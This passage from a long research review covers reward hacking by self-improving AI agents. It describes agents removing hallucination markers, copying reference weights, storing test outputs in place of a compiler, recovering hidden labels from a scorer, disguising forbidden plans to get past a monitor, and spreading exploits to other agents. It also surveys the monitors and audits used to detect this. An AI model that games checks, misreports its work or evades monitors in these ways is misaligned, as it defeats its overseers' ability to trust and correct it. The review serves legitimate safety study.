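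They also recommend keeping a complete lineage of every agent, with the code changes and scores. Sakana AI credits this record with making the removed markers easy to detect. It helped that node 114 was only two edits from the original agent and that its changes were short enough to read. A reviewer still has to notice that a change matters, and a perfect score is a more obvious reason to look than a small gain after dozens of ordinary edits. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complex for people to understand.

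To limit the damage an agent could do, the researchers also ran each one in a sandbox with strict time limits and restricted network access, and people monitored the results. These protections were much stronger than the first AI Scientist's, and the researchers report no harmful or malicious behaviour. But the protections could not have stopped the agent from removing the markers, because that was an ordinary edit to a file the agent was supposed to edit.

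Sakana AI's post summarises the safety record too favourably. It says reviews found modifications "focused solely on improving coding capabilities", but a few paragraphs later it describes the removed markers. The paper replaces "solely" with the more accurate "primarily". It also warns that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. The researchers are confident that their own experiments were safe, but think that scaled-up versions could be unsafe.

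The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that self-improvement could also make agents safer, for example by including transparency or a set of written principles in the score. The hallucination experiment was a first attempt at this. Node 96 was a mildly encouraging result, but the agent that had disabled the detector scored highest, which shows that a safety property can be exploited like any other objective once it is part of the score.

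The researchers also note the difficulty of getting a self-modifying system to keep written principles. They suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Lenat did something similar in Eurisko by setting aside code that its rules could not change. Schmidhuber had good reason to avoid unmodifiable software, because his proof of global optimality depends on there being none. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such proof to protect, and its outer search was already fixed.

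The experiment's weak point was that the researchers judged the agent by records it wrote itself. They had put the checking functions out of its reach but left the markers in a file it could edit. It would be safer to record tool calls in a fixed program between the agent and its tools, then compare that record with what the agent claimed to have run. The agent could still rearrange its own logs, but this would not change the fixed record. The comparison also would not rely on recognising the format of every fake call, because a claimed test run with no matching entry would expose the fake.

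## Research agents with a score to raise: how often they cheat

Of the cases so far, only the Self-Taught Optimizer has a rate of exploitation, which counts single edits. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often agents cheat over whole runs, in which an agent gets feedback on its score and can keep trying to raise it.

### Copying the answer on RE-Bench

METR published one of the first counts of how often models cheat in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks.

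The problem was worst on a task about speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model, i.e. trains an existing model further on new data. The score is the logarithm of the script's run time in seconds, so lower is better. To check that the faster script still does the same training, the evaluator compares the resulting weights w with the weights r from the original script. A solution is valid only if

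|w₁ − r₁| + |w₂ − r₂| + … < 5.3

where the sum runs over all the weights. Copying the original weights takes very little time and gives a difference of zero. A script that does no training at all therefore passes the check perfectly. METR found cheating in nearly every run of this task, and none of the changes it made to the prompt helped much.

A software engineer on a short AI safety course later ran the same task ten times with o3, and a language model judged all ten runs to be cheating. He suspected that o3 had misunderstood the task, so he added a sentence saying it could not just copy the reference model, then tried a much longer prompt that also banned copying. o3 still cheated with both prompts, which makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely.

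Ending the prompt with a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification worked better. The judge then found cheating in three runs out of ten. The engineer chose the wording because o3 had described the task as if it were a competition. When he rewrote the request as a casual message from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating. The drop from ten runs to three is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few runs, the true rate under the warning could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. He had also checked the judge on only a few examples.

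### Gains that disappear outside the test

Counts like these depend on a person or a model deciding what is cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) instead compared a score that the agent could see with one from a held-out test. They first tried this in a smaller study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which they reprint as an appendix.

The smaller study used 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench and ten problems from ALE-Bench, a benchmark of scheduling, packing and similar problems. On KernelBench, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The held-out test put the kernel into a complete network and measured how fast the network trained. On ALE-Bench, the agent saw its results on a limited set of test cases, and the researchers then scored its program on the full set.

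Each run lasted 100 steps. At each step the agent edited the code and measured the public score, and a tree search chose which versions to develop further. The researchers used three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) and repeated every combination of model, task and setting three times. They counted a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the held-out score did not. A kernel run met this test if the public speed-up was above 1 but the held-out speed-up was 1 or less, or if the kernel failed in the full network.

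By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs involved reward hacking. Those totals include runs that tested a remedy; without it, the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%. The three models ranked in opposite order on the two benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%), while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on KernelBench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%).

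The KernelBench figure probably includes many runs that most people would not call cheating. Suppose an operation takes 4% of the training time and the agent makes it twice as fast. Training should then be about 2% faster, but a small delay in passing data to the new kernel could cancel that out. The run would then count as reward hacking, even though the kernel is a real improvement on the task the agent was given.

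Other runs are better described as exploits. One example in the study is disabling gradients, which a network needs in order to learn. A kernel that doesn't support gradients can be faster in isolation but useless for training. An agent can also write a kernel for a few input sizes or lower the numerical precision of the whole program. None of these needs a flaw like the one that allowed the memory exploit in the AI CUDA Engineer's evaluator, because the public test measures speed correctly but covers too little.

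The problem grew as the search went on. After ten steps on KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. Zhao and colleagues think the search finds most of the legitimate improvements early and increasingly selects exploits after that. This fits the numbers, but kernels with real gains needn't have got worse, since the difference would also grow if the extra steps mainly produced public gains on tasks where the agent had previously achieved nothing.

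### Asking the agent to check itself

The study's remedy was "retrospection". During the run, the model reviewed the history of the search, including the code changes and scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, the system included this warning in later prompts. The researchers tried triggering a review at random after each step, with probability 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, and also whenever the public score reached a new best.

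| When the model reviewed the search | Reward hacking, KernelBench | Reward hacking, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score is the most sensible of these settings, since an exploit would show up first in those scores. It reduced reward hacking by 19 points on KernelBench but increased it by 21 on ALE-Bench. There is no obvious reason why about 15 random reviews in 100 steps should help when 10 or 20 do not, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The ALE-Bench figures are especially uncertain because they come from only ten problems.

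Retrospection also left the score unchanged. A model could identify an exploit and warn against it, but the search would still select the exploit if it had the higher public score.

### Whole programs built against visible tests

*SpecBench* itself applies the two-score method to much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. In a database task, for example, one test joins two tables and another groups rows. The held-out tests combine these features in a single query, and the specification warns that people will use the program in this way. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

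Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

Agents generally passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores with each of three search methods. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had gaps. Longer searches did not reliably close them.

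Gaps were also larger on bigger programs. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines, while some gaps reached 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. The often-quoted increase of 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in program size applies to the worst runs, because it is measured at the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds. Program size explains only a modest part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

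In one run, OpenAI's Codex agent had to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. It first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later, it compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, ran them and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new version recognised each test program and, instead of compiling it, produced code that printed the stored output.

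| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% |

The search chose the table as its final result because the table had the higher visible score. This is exploitation even by Skalse and colleagues' strict definition, since the proxy score rose while the true value fell. Selection can also discard honest work that the agent has already done.

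Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote separate code for separate features, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns from a joined table.

The gap is better read as a measure of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, and calling it reward hacking is misleading. The database was unfinished but still much better than the empty starting code, so its true quality had risen along with its score. An honest programmer of limited skill would leave the same kind of gap, and limited skill may also be why weaker models had larger ones.

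The paper's test of another compiler supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 had written that compiler under human supervision, using a different set of tests, so it could not have exploited SpecBench's visible tests. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features but often accepted invalid programs, a problem its developers' tests had not covered.

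Adding more visible tests did not consistently narrow the gap. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. An agent can learn from extra tests what it has missed, but they don't help much if it can't write the program.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In the studies above, the agents worked on problems with known solutions. In April 2026, researchers mostly at Anthropic reported on agents that worked on an open research question. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of a Claude Opus 4.6 agent look for better ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The weak model makes mistakes, and the aim is for the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The agents' score was the "performance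 gap recovered":

PGR = (a − a_weak) / (a_strong − a_weak)

Here a is the accuracy of the model the agent trained, a_weak is the accuracy of the weak teacher, and a_strong is the accuracy the strong model reaches with correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes. An agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned only the PGR. The agents still recovered labels from the score by changing one prediction and resubmitting the whole set. Each prediction was one of two options, so a higher score meant the new answer was correct, and a lower score meant the old one was. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

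Correcting five answers would raise the PGR by only 0.025 on a test with 1,000 examples and a 20-point difference between a_weak and a_strong. But the same method could recover every label, given enough submissions.

Agents also trained models with many random seeds (which set the random choices in training), kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. On math problems, they found that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they ran the proposed solutions to see which worked, without needing the weak teacher or the strong model's own judgment. These shortcuts produced high scores without answering the research question.

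Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was extreme, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. At more practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same hacks.

Wen and colleagues describe these hacks without giving rates. They used the mathematics and coding data only to check ideas from a third dataset, on chat preferences, which was harder to exploit. But the agents could submit as often as they liked there too, and the researchers acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, the data developers use to choose between versions. The score of 0.97 is therefore probably too high. In more informative tests on other data, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but not on coding. When the researchers tried one of the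 agents' methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

### A rate of 2.4%

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up study from August, did give a rate. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would make small models less prone to ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These agents had fewer ways to cheat than those in the earlier study. They submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not recover labels by changing one answer at a time. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, had to approve the code before any training began.

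After the runs, another monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the model's written reasoning. Opus 4.8 then reviewed every attempt the monitor flagged. This confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%.

| Kind of cheating | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Submitting an unchanged method again in the hope of a lucky score | 26 |
| Building training data that imitated the benchmark | 10 |
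| Disguising a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer | 8 |

The counts add up to more than 39 because some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. One agent, in its reasoning, described resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting an unchanged method can raise its best score. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 3 points above the method's true average. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well.

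Scores can also be inflated when agents follow the rules, though less than when they cheat. Chen and colleagues point out that their best results are biased upwards because they were the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. They also tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents never saw, and for all ten faults the top method beat the untrained model. This is good evidence that most of the progress was real.

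The monitor may have missed some cheating. It relied largely on agents writing down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating but warns that this might not hold for future models.

The fall from o3's 30% to 2.4% does not establish a trend, because the studies used different models and tasks, and Chen and colleagues had closed off several ways of cheating in advance. They also judged cheating by the agent's method, whereas Zhao and colleagues judged it by the result. An agent that honestly wrote a kernel that was fast only in isolation would therefore count as a reward hacker under Zhao's definition but not under Chen's.

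### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. METR uses a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same standard agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

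In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) similarly found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that July seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

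METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The rule for counting cheating runs can greatly affect a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, which suggests a time horizon below 16 hours. Leaving out the cheating runs gives 50%, and counting them as successes gives 70%, which suggests a time horizon above 16 hours.

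The usual rule gives an unremarkable 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from several months earlier. The article compares 270 hours with nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The usual rule makes sense for judging whether a model will do a job as asked, but it can understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

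Leaving out the cheating runs makes a model look more capable than it is if it cheats more often on tasks it can't solve. The exclusion also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

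## Whether tampering accumulates over generations of self-improvement

A self-improving agent can pass on a changed harness to all its descendants, so tampering might build up over generations, though selection might also remove it. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues found apparent tampering in most iterations of three systems, and the best agents in two of them still carried some of the tampering from the first few iterations. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's descendants hacked less than it did.

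### What Hyperagents can edit

How much a system can inherit depends on how much of itself it can edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure decided what each agent should change about itself. This worked for coding because an agent that fixes bugs well is also likely to edit its own code well, but learning to write better poetry would not necessarily make an agent a better programmer.

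*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which writes the edits, in one editable program. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of iterations left. It can change any of the code, including its own.

Some versions gave themselves a persistent memory or a way to track the performance of earlier agents. On held-out tests, accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.71, though part of this gain came from learning the required output format. The score for designing reward functions to train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers kept the original meta agent throughout, the final scores were only 0 and 0.213. Changes to the meta agent evidently contributed to the gains, so a fault in it could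 also affect every later edit in its lineage.

In the main experiments, the system could not change how it chose parents or how the researchers evaluated each version, although an appendix describes early tests in which it could modify how it chose parents.

### Five systems under audit

Wang and colleagues audited released runs of Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and three other systems. The other three are Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), in which a fixed meta-agent writes new agents; AFlow, which searches for good sequences of language-model calls; and ScientistOne, an automated research system that can edit its workspace and shared settings but does not evolve its own harness. The audit covered only each system's main runs, so it probably left out the experiment in which the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its markers.

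Each finding has two labels. One is the part of the loop that the edit affects, which may be execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation. The other is the obligation that the edit breaks:

| Obligation | An edit breaks it when |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | a measurement does not support the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | a record or output does not match what it stands for |
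| Procedural integrity | a calculation or decision departs from its required procedure |
| Authorization and access | an action reaches beyond its permitted boundary |
| Protected artifacts and state | a protected object loses its required contents or validity |
| Provenance | an item has the wrong source, run, version or producer |
| Completeness | something required is missing when a judgment takes place |

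Overwriting a measured accuracy just before saving it, for example, is a failure of representational fidelity in recording.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the code changes from each iteration and reported any tampering it found.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent | Where many findings fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | lineage not recoverable | execution (42%) |
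| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | evaluation (38%) |

Procedural integrity accounted for half of the findings in Hyperagents and 41% in ADAS, while provenance was the most common problem in AFlow (48%). The Darwin Gödel Machine's findings were more varied, with 27% concerning representational fidelity and 22% completeness. The percentages for ScientistOne and AFlow are particularly uncertain because they come from only 17 and 21 findings, respectively.

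The high rate for ADAS is surprising because its evaluator and its rule for keeping agents are outside the programs it writes. Many of the findings for ADAS may therefore be faults in how an agent runs that don't affect how reliable its score is.

The Hyperagents result is also hard to interpret. Most of its findings concern evaluation, yet the researchers kept the evaluation protocol fixed. Wang and colleagues classify code by what it does, so code an agent writes to check its own results probably counts as evaluation too. Editing that code could mislead later versions without changing the score used to choose parents.

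To test whether tampering accumulates, the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes scoring the same set of programs with the evaluator from before an edit, the evaluator from after it, and a protected reference. This would separate edits that changed which versions the system accepted from those that did not.

### How reliable the auditor is

The edits in these runs have no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues tested auditors on edits they had planted. They took recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, and had a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write one to five pairs of edits for each change. Each pair contained a tampering edit and a harmless one in the same place with the same apparent purpose. Because Sol wrote both, an auditor could not succeed just by recognising its style.

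In the harder of two tests, the auditor had to find the tampered lines within the whole change. These were some of the results:

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Harmless twins flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

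In the last row, the small trained model found more of the tampering than Luna did, but it also flagged most of the harmless edits, so a high detection rate is not enough on its own.

Luna was a reasonable choice for the price, but it named the correct part of the loop for only 40.2% of the planted tampering and the correct obligation for 46.0%. These figures count missed edits as errors. Among the edits it found, it named the correct part about 54% of the time and the correct obligation about 61% of the time. The comparison of where each system tampered is therefore much less reliable than the overall rates.

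Even a low false-positive rate matters when a change contains many edits. If an iteration has ten harmless edits, the chance that Luna flags at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

This assumes that its errors are independent and that the rate from the planted edits also applies to real ones. The chance is 62% with fifteen harmless edits, nearly the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 73% with twenty, nearly the rate for Hyperagents.

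False flags of this kind do not fully explain the Hyperagents result, though. Twenty harmless edits per iteration would produce 1.26 false flags on average, but the audit reported only 0.94 findings per iteration in total. The mismatch is larger for ADAS. Real tampering could spread the findings more evenly across iterations, but so could a model that tends to report one problem in whatever it reads.

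The share of false findings also depends on how common tampering is. If one edit in twenty is tampering, Luna would flag an average of 0.37 tampered edits and 0.60 harmless ones in a change with ten edits. The total of 0.97 is close to the number for Hyperagents, and about three in five of the flags would be false. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that the audit's results are compatible with a rate of tampering much lower than the headline figures.

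The true rate could also be higher. Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering, and natural tampering may be harder to spot. But the harmless twins imitated the purpose of tampering, so Luna may falsely flag ordinary edits less often. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's real findings by hand, but their main text doesn't report how many were correct.

Even a correct finding may not indicate cheating, because the definition ignores intent and so also covers careless code that corrupts a record. This broad definition helps keep a harness sound, but it makes "84.6% of iterations" a poor estimate of how often a system exploits its objective.

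### What the best agents inherited

Wang and colleagues traced the ancestors of the best agent at each iteration and counted the findings introduced along the way. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran for 80 to 100 iterations, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent. AFlow and ScientistOne had shorter runs and far fewer findings, and some of AFlow's final agents had none.

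This is good evidence that selection does not reliably remove flagged edits, but it does not show that selection favours them. At the average rate for Hyperagents, five or six successive changes would introduce about 5.2 findings. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, three would be enough to introduce 3.5. A search in which tampering had no effect on selection could therefore produce these totals if later edits seldom removed what earlier ones had added. False findings would accumulate in the same way.

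A flagged edit can survive because the search selects whole versions of the system. If a change combines a better file-editing tool with a faulty log, the tool can raise the score enough for both to pass to the next generation.

An edit can also be sound at first and become harmful later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that had to check for permission before acting. Language models repeatedly edited these programs to make them more efficient. One edit stored the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the user's access token changed version.

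The stored result passed all the tests. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else revoke permission without changing the token's version. A program that relied on the stored result would keep acting after permission was revoked. The original program was still correct because it checked permission every time.

The researchers did 48 runs using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code. In 22 of them, an unsafe program stayed selected through the end of 100 iterations because of its old scores, even though the archive also contained a correct program. When they selected from the same archives using current tests, all 48 choices were correct on the main tests, but six were unsafe on a separate set.

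The stored permission check shows how a fault can persist without any new reward for it. A search that relies on stored scores can keep choosing a version after the conditions behind its score have changed. The check was not tampering, since the saving was real when the model made it.

Detecting the fault was not always enough to remove it either. In another experiment, two models each proposed repairs to the same 42 failing programs. In 14 of these 84 attempts, the current program and both proposed repairs failed the tests. Under a common rule that keeps the current program when nothing passes, the unsafe program stayed in use in all 14 cases. Reverting to the original program instead restored safety every time.

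### A lineage that hacked less

The study by Srikanth and colleagues comes from Weco AI, which develops research agents, and several of the study's authors also worked on *SpecBench*. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a task and sees a public score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

A rewritten agent a works on T tasks and returns one solution, xₜ, for each. Its grade is

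g(a) = (1/T) × [r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + r_T(x_T)]

where rₜ is the score on private data for task t, which the research agent never sees. The new version becomes the basis for later rewrites only if its grade beats the best so far. Every version gets the same budget for each task, so it cannot win by spending more.

This rule works against a common kind of exploitation, in which an agent raises its public scores without raising its private ones by fitting its solutions too closely to the visible data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade did better than the current agent on the public scores and worse on the private ones. A search that used the public scores would have preferred these rewrites, though some may have been honest attempts that overfitted or got lucky.

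The separation is incomplete because the outer-loop agent sees the private grades of earlier versions. Over 99 proposals, it could gradually adapt its rewrites to the tasks behind those grades. It accepted seven of the proposals, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The final agent also scored higher than the starting agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, so most of the gain was probably real.

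The researchers then measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, a kind of task that had played no part in selection. As in the kernel tests by Zhao and colleagues, the agent saw only how fast its kernel ran alone, not how it performed in training a complete network. The researchers counted reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast alone, but kept less than half of that speed-up in training or crashed. The test covered 38 pairs of a kernel and a network:

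| Agent | Pairs with reward hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | about 21 | 55% |
| Agent from step 47 | about 15 | 39% |
| Final agent, from step 85 | about 12 | 32% |
| Agent designed by people | about 15 | 39% |

The fall in the hacking rate along the lineage, from 55% to 32%, is encouraging but uncertain. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the drop would be roughly 2 to 45 percentage points. The final agent and the human-designed one differ by only about three pairs, which could easily be chance. The researchers also report hacking rates only for agents from one of the three runs of the outer loop they completed, so these results come from a single lineage.

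Like those earlier tests, this measure can misclassify a legitimate kernel as reward hacking. The trend may therefore partly reflect better judgment about which improvements carry over, and such judgment would still be useful.

Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites caused the fall. One plausible cause is an instruction to write solutions that generalise, added to every coding prompt along with a reminder of the hidden test data. Another change made the search develop several approaches instead of always building on the highest-scoring solution. A third penalised unusually high scores in case they were due to luck. The researchers replayed this rule on the held-out runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose, so it probably contributed nothing.

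The final agent also changed how one task's test handled errors. The private scoring script crashed on all its test cases if any one of them failed, so the agent added a patch that let the evaluation continue after a failure. It described the patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". Srikanth and colleagues treat this as a repair, which seems right.

The patch is still hard for an auditor to judge, because it could raise the agent's grade without improving its research ability, and similar code could hide real failures. To distinguish the patch from such code, a reviewer has to know how the script should have treated a failed case. The patch also suggests that the private evaluation was not entirely isolated from the agent's code.

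### Spread between agents

Exploits can also spread when one agent reads another's work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained models that learned to get past a coding test without solving the problem. Some ended the test program early with a success code, and others added a settings file that reported failed tests as passes. The researchers then gave these models' code to other models as examples from a teammate. The examples came from different problems, so the other models could not copy the answers.

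The settings-file exploit often spread. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed hack in 84.9% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%. The rate was 17.4% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The exploit that ended the test early spread less, probably because it looked unrelated to the task, while a settings file looks like ordinary test code.

The researchers counted a hack as confirmed only if the code contained a known exploit, passed the flawed test and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 such cases by hand and agreed with every label. This makes the rates more reliable than those from the harness audit, but they cover only three known exploits in Python tasks. The researchers also produced the source agents deliberately, so the rates don't show how often an exploit would arise and spread without such a source.

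GPT-5.5 had a low hacking rate on its first attempt, but when that submission failed and it received the error message, it used the settings-file hack in about 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the number of examples. Exploits also spread through shared memory and written plans. When a source agent acted as planner for Llama 3.3 70B, Llama produced hacks on up to 40.9% of problems, even though the planner wrote no code for it.

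In another experiment, agents passed code along a chain, and only the first agent saw the source's work. Each later agent received passing submissions from the one before. Across all the problems, honest solutions usually diluted the hacks, but on hard problems the hacks often persisted, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro they became more common. Comments justifying the exploit also became more frequent and more persuasive.

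Hu and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let xₜ be the share of passing submissions at step t that are hacks, and let k be the number of examples each agent sees. When hacks are rare, the chance that one of the examples is a hack is about kxₜ. If θ is the chance that an agent copies a hack when it sees exactly one, and u₀ is the chance that it passes without seeing any, then

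xₜ₊₁ ≈ R × xₜ, where R = kθ / u₀

Hacks become more common if R is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. With five examples and a 6% chance of copying, an agent that passes 60% of problems without hacked examples has an R of 0.5. If it passes only 20%, R is 1.5. A starting share of 4% would fall to about 2% in the easier case and rise to about 6% in the harder one. The model describes only how existing hacks spread, because it assumes that agents never invent new ones.

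In some tests, a coordinating model that saw each agent's past results assigned work more often to an agent that hacked than to an otherwise similar agent that did not. When agents combined several solutions into one, hacks survived mainly if no honest agent had passed. Reviews by the coding model or a separate model reduced the number of hacks, but the reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

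A meta agent that reads earlier versions and their scores is in a similar position to the agents in these chains. Hu and colleagues did not test self-improving agents, but their results suggest that even a version without descendants could influence later agents that read its code.

### Why tampering can build up while hacking falls

The audit by Wang and colleagues counts edits to the harness, whether or not they affect how an agent behaves on new tasks, while the AIDE² study by Srikanth and colleagues measures behaviour on new tasks. An agent could inherit a faulty log from an early ancestor, which the audit would count, and also learn to write kernels that work better in training, which the kernel test would record as an improvement.

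The systems also differ in which versions they build on. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps almost any version that can still edit code, so a weak or faulty version may later become a parent. AIDE² built only on the best version so far, as judged on data the research agent could not see. Under Hu and colleagues' model, grading on hidden data should remove some hacks before other versions can learn from them.

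However, selecting on hidden scores only removes tampering that affects those scores. AIDE² would keep an edit that falsifies a log, along with any useful changes, if the log doesn't affect the hidden scores. The AIDE² lineage might look much like the others under the same audit, and the patch to the scoring script is an obvious edit for an auditor to flag. Hyperagents also used held-out data to choose parents on some tasks, so hidden scores alone may not explain the different results.

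Another difference is that one human-designed agent did all the rewriting in the main AIDE² run. A fault in a research agent could lower its grade but not affect how the next rewrite was made. In Hyperagents, a faulty meta agent writes its own successors. Srikanth and colleagues also tried using the agent from step 47 to do the rewriting. Across three runs with each, the average grade was 0.780 with that agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one, but the comparison did not measure reward hacking.

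The clearest test would be to apply both methods to the same lineages, auditing the code from AIDE² and running the kernel test on successive versions of Hyperagents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* also suggests developing the same inherited code further under both the old and the revised improvement procedures. Inheritance is the likely cause if faults spread equally under both, but if they spread faster under the revised procedure, the system has become worse at improving itself safely.

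## Why the exploits were not foreseen

In most of these cases, the designers learned of the exploit only after a run had produced it. The table compares eight of these cases. The last column shows when the exploit appeared in the run or, for the AI CUDA Engineer, how long outsiders took to report it.

| System | What it changed or exploited | Forbidden? | How people found it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
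| Eurisko | credit records, to which a rule added its own name | no ban reported | Lenat monitored a rule with near-maximum worth | among the first rules Eurisko wrote |
| Evolved software repairs | files of correct answers, which one program deleted | no ban reported | many programs had perfect scores at once | after several generations |
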